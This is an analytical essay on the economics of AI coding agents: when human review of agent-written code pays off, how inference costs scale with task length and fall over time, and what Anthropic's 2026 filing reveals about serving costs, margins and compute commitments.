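Some evidence suggests that human and AI reviewers notice different problems. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 78% of cases where a human and an AI reviewed the same AI-written file, the human raised a concern that the AI had missed. The AI reviewers focused on formatting and broken references, while the humans focused on missing or outdated content. Human and AI reviews may well overlap more for ordinary code, because it has tests and clearer standards.

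Reviewers' time is also scarce. If an engineer could save $500 by spending the next hour on another change, reviewing this one costs $500, and the threshold in the $5,000 example drops to 82.6%. In this case, cheap inference does reduce human review, though indirectly. Agents produce more changes, which compete for the same reviewers, so the less risky ones go unreviewed even though the agent has become no more reliable. The firm should rank changes by how much an hour of review would save and review those with the highest savings first.

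Busy reviewers may also read less carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human comments per line on AI-assisted pull requests had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate. Cleaner code could explain part of the drop. If reviewers spend half as long and catch half as much, the threshold doesn't change, because the rule depends on the ratio of *r* to *d*. If they spend the same time but catch half as much, the threshold falls to 91.7%.

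Delay adds to the cost of review. If waiting a day for a reviewer holds back a feature worth $100 a day, the threshold falls to 92.4%. What the team learns from review lowers its net cost. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) proposes, based on practitioners' accounts, that thorough review spreads knowledge of the code through a team and that reviewing skill depends on practice. If each review teaches the team something worth $40, its net cost is $80 and the threshold rises to 97.2%. If it teaches them something worth more than $120, review is worth its cost even when the agent never fails. Nobody seems to have measured this value, and a firm whose engineers change jobs every two years won't capture all of it.

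The firm may not bear the whole loss, either. Suppose a failure costs $100,000, but $95,000 of that falls on customers who can't recover it. The firm will drop the reviewer once the success rate reaches 95.8%, although the full loss would justify keeping one until 99.8%. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to become common. They argue that as the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, releasing unverified work becomes rational for each firm while the risk builds up elsewhere.

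Finally, the firm has to know *p*. By a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to AI work, about 70 audits in a row without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 4.2%. Showing that it is below 0.2% takes about 1,500. Both figures assume that the auditor misses nothing. If auditors catch only 60% of failures, the firm would need about 120 and 2,500 clean audits, all on the same kind of task. A firm that makes twenty such changes a year won't finish before the next model comes out.

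A reviewer who overestimates the accuracy of the work may skip checks that would save time overall. Lijo gave an AI reviewer drafts of financial briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When told that the rate was 3%, it skipped most checks, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times stated in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of trouble. The experiment involved one AI model and no people, but a manager who has just read an impressive benchmark score could easily make the same mistake.

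### Does the last part of automation cost the most?

One argument against removing people altogether comes from factory planning. Factory owners automate the easy steps first, and eventually each remaining step costs more to automate than to leave to a worker. Proponents also argue that small departures from the intended design compound in software. If each change takes the code 5% further from what the team wanted, ten changes take it 63% further.

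The break-even rule supports the first part. Suppose an agent is right 97% of the time on every kind of change. Dropping review saves the firm $120 per change, but it raises the expected cost of failures by $14 when $1,000 is at stake, $86 when $5,000 is, and almost $1,800 when $100,000 is. Removing the human therefore does get much more expensive for the highest-stakes changes, but only if reliability stays fixed. At 99.9% success, dropping review adds just $60 in the $100,000 case, which is less than the $120 saved, so the firm should do it. Rising marginal costs explain why a firm with current models would stop partway, but they don't set a limit for later models.

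The build-up of small errors is a better reason to expect people to stay, because *L* grows with every new change that relies on an old flaw. Still, the 63% figure assumes that every departure goes in the same direction and that nobody corrects any of them. If checks removed 60% of each departure, ten changes would leave the code 22% off course. Reading each change also won't help much when no single one looks wrong, so an engineer who reviews the whole design once a month might do more good than one who approves every pull request.

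### Do agent costs outgrow the task?

A second argument is that agents become uneconomic on long tasks, however cheap the tokens. A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task. An agent's cost per attempt does roughly the same, but longer attempts fail more often, so the firm pays for more of them per success. If the failure rate is constant and the reviewer recognises every failure,

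cost per success = (*c* + *vw*) × *t* × 2^(*t*/*T*50),

where *t* and *T*50 are again the task's length and the agent's 50% horizon, *c* is the agent's inference cost per human hour of work, *w* is the engineer's hourly cost and *v* is review time as a share of the task's length.

Suppose the engineer costs $120 an hour, inference costs $12, review takes a fifth as long as the task, and the horizon is 40 hours. The agent is then cheaper than the engineer on tasks of up to 69 hours. Free inference would raise that limit only to 93 hours, because the firm would still pay people to review the failures. Doubling the horizon would raise it to 139 hours. Reliability therefore matters more than token prices, as the argument claims and the break-even rule implies.

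The exact limit depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With the logistic curve that fits GPT-5, the limit is 113 hours instead of 69. The calculation needs only the share of finished tasks that succeed, so it isn't affected by the dispute over whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

The explosion in costs beyond the limit is less convincing, because it requires the firm to keep retrying. A sensible firm would hand the task to an engineer after the first failure. Its total cost would then be at most one agent run, one review and the engineer's time, all of which grow in line with the task's size. With these numbers, trying the agent first is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 30%, since inference and review together cost 30% as much as the engineer.

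The firm can also split the task. An agent given an entire 80-hour job succeeds a quarter of the time, at a cost of $11,520 per success, compared with $9,600 for an engineer. Splitting the job into eight ten-hour pieces and checking each before the next begins lowers the cost to about $3,400. Zhao found some support for splitting in the experiments with artificial tasks. When a model received the second half of a long calculation as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell to roughly that of a short task.

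Somebody or something has to confirm that intermediate value, and not every project can be split this way. Where splitting is possible, it reduces the time people spend on the 80-hour job from 64 hours of review to 19, but they would have to check the agent's work nine or ten times instead of four.

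## Is an hour of agent work getting cheaper or dearer?

The calculations for the 80-hour job assumed that inference costs $12 for every hour of human work an agent replaces. The cost of doing the same task falls quickly as newer and smaller models become able to do it. But using the most capable model may get more expensive, because each generation can do longer tasks and uses more tokens to finish them.

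Ben Cottier's talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes both trends. Reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, do better when users spend more on running them. The price of reaching any given benchmark score, however, has been falling at least ninefold a year. The first trend affects what a firm pays for work that agents can only just do, and the second affects how long it must wait for that price to fall.

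### Ord's cost curves

In December 2025 Toby Ord asked whether the cost of achieving the lengthening time horizons on METR's chart was also growing. By his count, models had grown 4,000-fold in size over seven years and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold, which together meant about 400 million times as much computation per task. The tasks had grown only several thousand-fold in length, from a few seconds to a few hours. Cheaper chips and better software offset much of the difference, but Ord thought the cost of peak performance could still be growing exponentially.

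Spending more per task isn't a problem if the tasks get longer just as fast. Ord therefore looked at hourly cost, defined as the inference cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent uses $20 of inference on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however long the agent takes. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, as they did in 2026, the cost per task can also grow tenfold without raising the hourly cost.

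METR couldn't give Ord the figures because it runs each model until extra tokens stop helping, and sometimes well past that point, so its total spending doesn't show how little would have been enough. Ord worked from a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows the horizon *H* that each model reaches with a budget of *B* dollars per task, so the hourly cost is *B*/*H*. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

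Each model's curve rises steeply and then flattens. Ord called the point where the hourly cost is lowest the model's "sweet spot". There, the curve just touches a line of constant hourly cost and has a slope of 1. Before that point, 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and after it by less. He placed the "saturation point" where the slope falls to 0.1, so that 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He acknowledged that 0.1 was arbitrary.

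People have no such plateau. Hiring a person for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task, at roughly $120 an hour on METR's chart. Ord's readings for models released in 2024 and 2025 are below.

| Model | Where on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the plateau | $13 |
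| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | Tasks of 1.5 hours, its full horizon | $350 |

GPT-5's budget rises from about $10 for the 45-minute task to $240 for the two-hour task, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. At its full horizon, o3 costs $525 per attempt and fails half the time, while an engineer would do the same task for $180.

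Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, although the correlation was weak at the models' cheapest points. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending on inference was driving part of METR's trend. If so, practical use would fall further and further behind the reported horizons. He compared the best models to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible rather than practical.

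Ord acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that he hadn't fitted a trend against their release dates. He also noted that some models submitted answers only when their budget was nearly gone, which distorted the ends of their curves. He was puzzled by how expensive OpenAI's models looked. The $350 figure for o3 is shaky because METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. A later METR chart that counted tokens instead of dollars showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others.

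### Budgets are not bills

A later reanalysis of METR's public data found a more basic problem with Ord's method. His curves show how large a budget a model needs, which can be far more than it spends on a typical task. METR fits each horizon to results from the whole suite, so an occasional success on an eight-hour task can lengthen a two-hour horizon. The budget must cover that eight-hour task, but Ord's method divides it by two hours.

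GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29, but the model needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models in the reanalysis, hourly costs calculated with Ord's method were 9 to 64 times higher than the median for successful runs near each model's horizon.

For the leading models, those runs cost roughly 3% as much as a person, or about $3.60 an hour at Ord's human rate. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Successful runs may be cheaper than average, since agents probably succeed on the easier tasks of any given length. But including the failures didn't produce an upward trend either. It mainly raised the figures for reasoning models such as o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive.

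The reanalysis also estimated the longest tasks that models could finish half the time without exceeding a fixed share of the human cost. The length of these tasks doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, which is $3.75 an hour. If extra spending were responsible for METR's trend, task length should have grown more slowly under a cap. The strictest caps excluded some models, which left fewer points for estimating the trend.

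This is better evidence than Ord's curves for a firm that wants to know what typical tasks cost, but it has gaps. METR's data record only the total number of tokens in a run, so the costs assume an even split between the tokens a model reads and the more expensive ones it writes. Differences between harnesses also affect the comparison. The reanalysis predates GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the 3% ratio holds for a week's work. If the ratio held, one attempt at a 40-hour task would cost about $144, compared with $4,800 for an engineer.

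In another reply to Ord, a contributor to *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* found it implausible that a two-hour task is worth exactly twice as much as a one-hour task, as it is under METR-style accounting. An agent that builds a whole feature saves an engineer from dividing up the job and joining the pieces, so a firm might pay more per hour for it. That would make a rising hourly cost easier to bear, but it isn't evidence that the cost is stable.

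*Agent economics*, a February 2026 estimate based on Ord's half-life model, agreed with him because retries add to the cost and only a longer horizon can reduce that cost much. It assumed that longer horizons would require a breakthrough in continual learning (models that keep learning as they work), which some people think is 5 to 20 years away. But horizons kept doubling every few months during 2026.

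### Why spending might keep rising

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. Customers then have to pay for those outputs every time they run the model. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but not the cost of inference.

He thinks reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns, based on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, an American mathematics contest, using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, gaining 60 points from reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much training compute (100 × 100).

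Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but puts little weight on the 10,000 figure because OpenAI's charts had few data points and no numbers on their compute axes. Better training methods can also change the slope a lot. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer method as with an older one.

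Epoch AI's main objection is that the high cost is temporary. Ord's hourly-cost comparison includes only models that were among the best available at their release, so it doesn't show how cheap the same work becomes later. Ord's mechanism can hold for each new generation of models even if last year's tasks keep getting cheaper.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. Each token cost roughly three times as much, but the bill still fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of fivefold a year.

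The price of a given ability falls as developers train models to reason more concisely and as each generation of chips does more computation per dollar. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one's output, which is called distillation. Epoch AI estimated that the overall price falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that cost $50,000 when it first became possible would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

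In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the trend more carefully and found a faster decline. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline was 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles.

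Their most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o3 reached 75% at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold reduction by their calculation. Prices don't keep falling that fast, though. Across the benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given score fell 75-fold a year right after a model first reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

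None of the five benchmarks tests software engineering. A small model that answers science questions well may still lose track of a large code base. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and it expects models below some size to lack strong general agentic abilities however well developers distil them. A 13-fold fall in the cost of exam answers may therefore come with a much smaller fall in the cost of a reliable bug fix.

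A broader index shows much slower progress. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores to estimate how the price per token changed at constant ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, so the whole decline came from new models offering more ability for similar money. Half of the decline occurred in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini appeared. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a modest drop.

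The two rates differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. Zhu's main index also doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token at equal performance rose even though the total cost fell. Cost per task is the more useful measure for a firm, because it pays for the finished task and can choose the cheapest model that does it.

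For completed tasks, though, Zhu could neither establish nor rule out a quality-adjusted decline. The data relied on token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch's data, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

Zhu's results do give a reason to distrust benchmark-based estimates of fast price declines. Of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test for contamination, six showed a pattern consistent with models having trained on the questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it made the estimated price decline much slower under two of Zhu's three methods. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly and still overstate the ability of a cheap new model.

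### Training efficiency is a different quantity

Estimates of algorithmic progress often appear beside these price trends, but they usually measure the cost of creating a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and asked how much training compute a model needs to reach a given point on it. They assumed that

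*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is ability, *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

That sixfold figure is very uncertain. Across the Llama families, it ranges from no improvement to 50-fold a year, mainly because *k* is hard to estimate. The two older families imply fourfold or fivefold gains, and Llama 3.1 implies about twentyfold.

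Even an exact figure wouldn't give the price of inference. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of text it reads, while the compute needed to produce each token depends mainly on size. If developers saved five-sixths of the training compute by using a sixth of the text, the model would be just as expensive to run. If they instead cut size and text each by a factor of about 2.4, each token would need about 2.4 times less compute. Developers may also train a small model for longer to make inference cheaper, even though this makes training less efficient.

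Kaplan (2026), describing Anthropic's progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic can evidently improve its models without relying mainly on larger training runs. This weakens one reason to expect each token to get more expensive, but Ord's main concern was the number of tokens a task takes.

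### How long is the lag?

Suppose agents can first do a certain kind of work at $350 an hour, Ord's figure for o3. If the price of that ability then falls by a factor of *R* each year, the wait until it reaches a target price is

months = 12 × ln(350/target) / ln *R*.

If the price falls sixfold a year, an hour of agent work will cost $120 after about seven months, the same as an hour of the engineer's time. The firm still won't break even at that price, because half the attempts fail and all of them need review. If review again takes a fifth as long as the task, it adds $24 an hour. An hour of agent work replaces $60 of the engineer's time on average, so the firm breaks even when inference costs $36 an hour.

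| Annual fall in price | Basis | Months until $120 | Months until $36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores | 3 | 6 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 5 | 11 |
| 6-fold | Within Epoch AI's range of 5 to 10 | 7 | 15 |
| 3-fold | Illustration | 12 | 25 |
| 2-fold | Illustration | 19 | 39 |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu's index of prices per token | 25 | 54 |

At most of these rates, a high launch price delays the use of agents by months or a few years. If prices stopped falling, as Zhu's index did in the first half of 2026, the delay would last until they began falling again. But the firm may not have to wait at all. If Ord's method overstated o3's hourly cost by a factor of three, the true cost was already below $120, and the reanalysis of METR's data suggests that the method overstates costs by far more.

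Even a short lag matters when horizons are growing quickly. At METR's recent pace, horizons double every 3.6 months, so they would double about twice during a seven-month lag. The longest tasks agents could do for $120 an hour would then be about a quarter as long as the longest they could do at any price. At Zhu's slower rate of price decline, the lag would be longer, and those tasks would be less than a hundredth as long.

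Ord's prediction that this gap will keep widening holds only if launch prices per hour keep rising. If they tripled every year while the price of fixed ability fell sixfold, the lag would grow by about seven months a year. Affordable horizons would still double, but every 5.8 months instead of every 3.6. If launch prices stayed level, affordable and frontier horizons would double at the same rate, which roughly matches the reanalysis's results under a spending cap.

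## What sets the price of running frontier models?

A provider's cost per token depends mainly on how many customers can share its chips at once, but the price it charges can be far higher than that cost. Anthropic's 2026 stock-market filing implies that it spent about 15 cents serving customers for every dollar they paid. Competition and chip supply therefore probably affect a firm's bill more than the running cost does.

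### From prompt to answer

A frontier model runs on a group of chips, which the provider owns or rents. The model first reads the prompt and can process thousands of its tokens in parallel, so the chips do a lot of work each time they fetch the model's parameters from memory. Writing the answer is less efficient because each token depends on the one before it. The chips must fetch the parameters again for every token, and they spend much of their time waiting for memory. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) gives this as the reason that writing costs more than reading.

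Providers lower the cost by batching, which means producing the next token for many customers each time they fetch the parameters. But the chips must also store separate intermediate results for each customer's context, which is all the text the model is working from. Longer contexts take up more memory.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the size of these effects. Suppose a group of chips rents for $24 an hour and has 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 40,000 gigabytes a second. The model's parameters take up 400 gigabytes, and a context of 100,000 tokens takes up 10 gigabytes. To produce one token for each customer, the chips read the parameters once and each customer's context once.

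| Customers sharing the chips | Context per customer | Tokens per second for each | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very short | 100 | $67 |
| 20 | 100,000 tokens | 67 | $5 |
| 60 | 100,000 tokens | 40 | $2.80 |
| 6 | 1 million tokens | 40 | $28 |

When sixty customers fill the memory, each token costs 1/24 as much as it would with only one customer. With million-token contexts, only six customers fit, so each token costs ten times as much as it does with sixty. Leaving the chips idle half the time doubles the cost per token.

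Providers' price lists reflect some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a fast mode that is up to twice as fast for twice the price. That is close to the trade-off between 60 customers and 20 in the table, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it gets the extra speed. OpenAI also doubles Astra's input price and raises its output price by 50% when a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Anthropic has no such surcharge on Fable 5.1, even for contexts of a million tokens, so its customers with short contexts may be subsidizing those with long ones.

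### Why agents use so much

At every step, an agent's harness sends the model the whole context again: the instructions, the files the agent has opened, the commands it has run and their results. If the context grows by the same amount at each step, an agent that takes twice as many steps reads about four times as many tokens.

Most of that text is the same as in the previous request, so providers store the intermediate results and reuse them, which is called caching. The stored results can be reused only up to the first change in the text, because a change alters the results for everything after it. Harnesses therefore add new material at the end when possible.

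OpenAI and Anthropic launched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two days apart in September 2026, both at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Cached text costs $1.00 per million tokens on Astra and $0.25 on Fable 5.1. An agent that works for 200 steps with an average context of 100,000 tokens, writing 200,000 tokens in all, processes a total of 20 million tokens of context.

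| | No caching | Fable 5.1, cached | Astra, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 20 million tokens | $200 | $5 | $20 |
| Writing 200,000 tokens | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $210 | $15 | $30 |

The cached totals leave out the first reading of each new token, which would add roughly $2. If the run does two hours of an engineer's work, its hourly cost on Fable 5.1 is $7.50 with caching and $105 without. Caching lowers this firm's bill more than switching to a cheaper model would. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 has list prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches technology businesses. An uncached run on Sonnet 5.5 would cost $42, nearly three times as much as the cached run on Fable 5.1.

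The chips account for nearly all of this cost. Anthropic also hosts the agent's working environment, where it runs commands and keeps its files, for 8 cents per hour of activity.

Harnesses can also shorten the context by replacing old material with a summary. That saves tokens, but the summary may omit why an earlier fix failed, and the agent may then try that fix again. OpenAI's Codex has an experimental alternative in which Astra keeps notes and can search its earlier context.

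List prices alone don't show which model is cheaper for a given job. eWeek compared results from several testers. On one general set of tasks, Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task and Astra $1.67, because Astra used far fewer tokens. In a set of 12 coding jobs, Fable cost $113 and Astra $198. The second test is closer to what a software firm buys, but 12 jobs are too few to establish which model is cheaper for coding.

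### What the 85% margin covers

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing American companies must make before selling shares to the public, disclosed the company's accounts on 26 October. An amendment a week later added the third quarter. Revenue was $33.2 billion from January to September 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

The most widely repeated number is Anthropic's 85% gross margin, which appears in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026 and a cost of serving customers of $2.4 billion, which gives 85%. That figure doesn't deduct the compute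 Anthropic uses to develop new models or the pay of the researchers who develop them.

Research costs more than serving customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts Anthropic's total compute bill for the half-year at $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers. After paying for all its compute, Anthropic kept about 45% of revenue. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis similarly distinguish an 85% margin on inference from a 41% "compute margin", according to *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* (许). Kahn puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion, which is more than the total compute bill, so that figure may include other research costs.

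The split between research and service also involves some judgement, because companies can run both on the same chips and use quiet hours for experiments. If Anthropic counts those hours as research, its gross margin looks better than that of a company with no research to fill them. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that the filing doesn't give token volumes, cost per token or the share of contracted capacity in use. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the margin on a particular model, or on long agent runs separately from short chats.

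The margin is also recent. According to the economist Brad DeLong, SemiAnalysis estimated before the filing that Anthropic's inference margin had risen from about 38% to over 70% within a year. Lorica (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO* that revenue per dollar of compute, including research, rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third.

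### Are today's prices subsidised?

Many people expect AI prices to jump once investors stop covering the losses. If they're right, a firm that replaces its reviewers with agents today could be unable to afford the agents in two years. "Losses" here can mean that customers pay less than it costs to serve them, or that they cover that cost but not the research behind the next model.

Anthropic's metered customers, who pay by the token, pay more on average than they cost to serve. They brought in about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Even if they accounted for the entire $2.4 billion cost of serving customers, the margin on metered use would still be 82%. The conclusion holds however Anthropic divided its compute between research and service, because $13.1 billion is more than the whole compute bill.

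Flat subscriptions, which brought in the other $3.2 billion, are harder to judge. Even if they had accounted for the whole $2.4 billion cost, their margin would have been about 25%. But this margin depends on how Anthropic divided its compute bill, and it is an average over light and heavy users.

A heavy user can get tokens worth much more at list prices than the subscription costs. Anthropic's largest individual plan costs $200 a month, which would pay for 13 of the 200-step runs at list prices. At the company's average serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would start to lose money on that subscriber after about 90 runs a month, or roughly four every working day. Between 13 and 90 runs, the subscriber gets a discount and Anthropic still makes money, so comparing a plan's usage with list prices overstates the subsidy. Larger firms mostly don't get this discount, because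 Anthropic's enterprise plans charge for each seat and bill usage at metered rates.

Some companies that resell models have sold below cost. The Information reported that the coding company Cursor had a gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026. It also found that some start-ups count part of their inference costs as marketing, which inflates their reported gross margins. A firm that buys its agents through a reseller that sells below cost has more reason to expect a price rise.

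In May, before the filing appeared, the technology critic Ed Zitron made the sceptical case in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (Where's Your Ed At). He suspected that Anthropic was recognising revenue from discounted credits and annual contracts too early, and that it might have cut back on training to look profitable. The suspicion about training fits badly with accounts in which research took most of the compute. Early recognition could have turned a real loss on serving customers into an 85% margin only if it had overstated revenue almost sevenfold.

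Including research costs brings the result much closer to break-even. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half, about 4% of revenue, so prices 4% higher would have covered all its operating costs if customers had used as much. In that sense, investors were still paying for a small part of the product, but a firm buying it could easily absorb a 4% price rise.

Anthropic's suppliers could also be subsidizing it. Amazon and Google sell it compute and own shares in it. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each cloud company and hadn't filed the contracts. If the suppliers charged half the normal price, the true cost of service would be $4.8 billion and the margin about 70%. That margin is still large, but Anthropic couldn't afford as much research if it paid the normal price. This may not apply to OpenAI, whose accounts aren't public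 and which may be selling the same $50 tokens at a much lower profit.

### What could push prices up

The best recent evidence on chip rental comes from Anthropic's third quarter. The company needed more capacity than it had reserved and spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill for the quarter, on compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended filing as stating that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations turned a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss.

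The filing doesn't give the size of the premium. But even if Anthropic's cost of serving customers doubled, its gross margin would fall only from 85% to 70%, so more expensive chips alone wouldn't force it to raise prices. A chip shortage could, because a provider with no spare chips has to turn some customers away or charge them all more.

Anthropic can't fix a shortage quickly, since it typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Memory is a particular bottleneck. PitchBook notes that high-bandwidth memory limits how fast models write, and that companies building new data centres are competing for it. Longer agent runs worsen the shortage because their contexts take up more of this memory. Chips also need electricity and buildings, which take longer to arrange than a price change.

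Flexible contracts offer some relief but can also end at a bad time. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

Customers may end up competing for chips more with AI companies' own research than with each other. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, yet it spent well over twice as much on computing for research. It may have had no more customers to serve at those prices, but it also clearly expects a lot from research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI, with a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In its amended filing, Anthropic says it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding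 up progress. If an hour of chip time becomes worth more for research, customers will have to pay more for it.

That choice could also lower prices. If Anthropic had moved all of its research compute to customers, it could have served nearly four times as much in the first half. A company that needed cash or had a disappointing year in research could greatly increase supply without building anything.

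### What could push prices down

Anthropic has promised to buy far more compute than it uses now. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, about $447.5 billion before 2031, and almost all the rest by 2045. Third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, so the commitments due in those 12 months would absorb all of it.

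Most of this money is hard to get back. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that 70% of the $630 billion in seven contracts was non-cancellable. Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion in revenue by the end of September, and many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with an airline that leases aircraft and pays for them whether or not the seats are full. The airline cuts fares to fill empty seats because another passenger costs it very little. A model provider with idle chips has the same incentive, and an 85% margin leaves it plenty of room to cut prices. If demand in 2027 falls short of what the laboratories expected when they signed these contracts, token prices could drop quickly even though chips cost as much as before.

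Competition has already lowered prices somewhat. Anthropic estimated that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or around 3% of what its third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. The cuts were uneven. Cached reading on Fable 5.1, for example, costs 75% less than on the previous model, which helps agents far more than chatbots.

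Competition lowers the prices of the newest models more slowly, because customers will pay extra for them. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. Analysts at SemiAnalysis think OpenAI may have to compete on price for a long time if it can't regain the lead in quality. By the same reasoning, a lab with a clear lead could keep its prices high until a rival catches up.

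Open-weight models limit how long that can last. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to one, and competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. American hosts such as Fireworks offer Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2.5, on the earlier Kimi K2.5, so it no longer has to pay a frontier laboratory's margin on every request.

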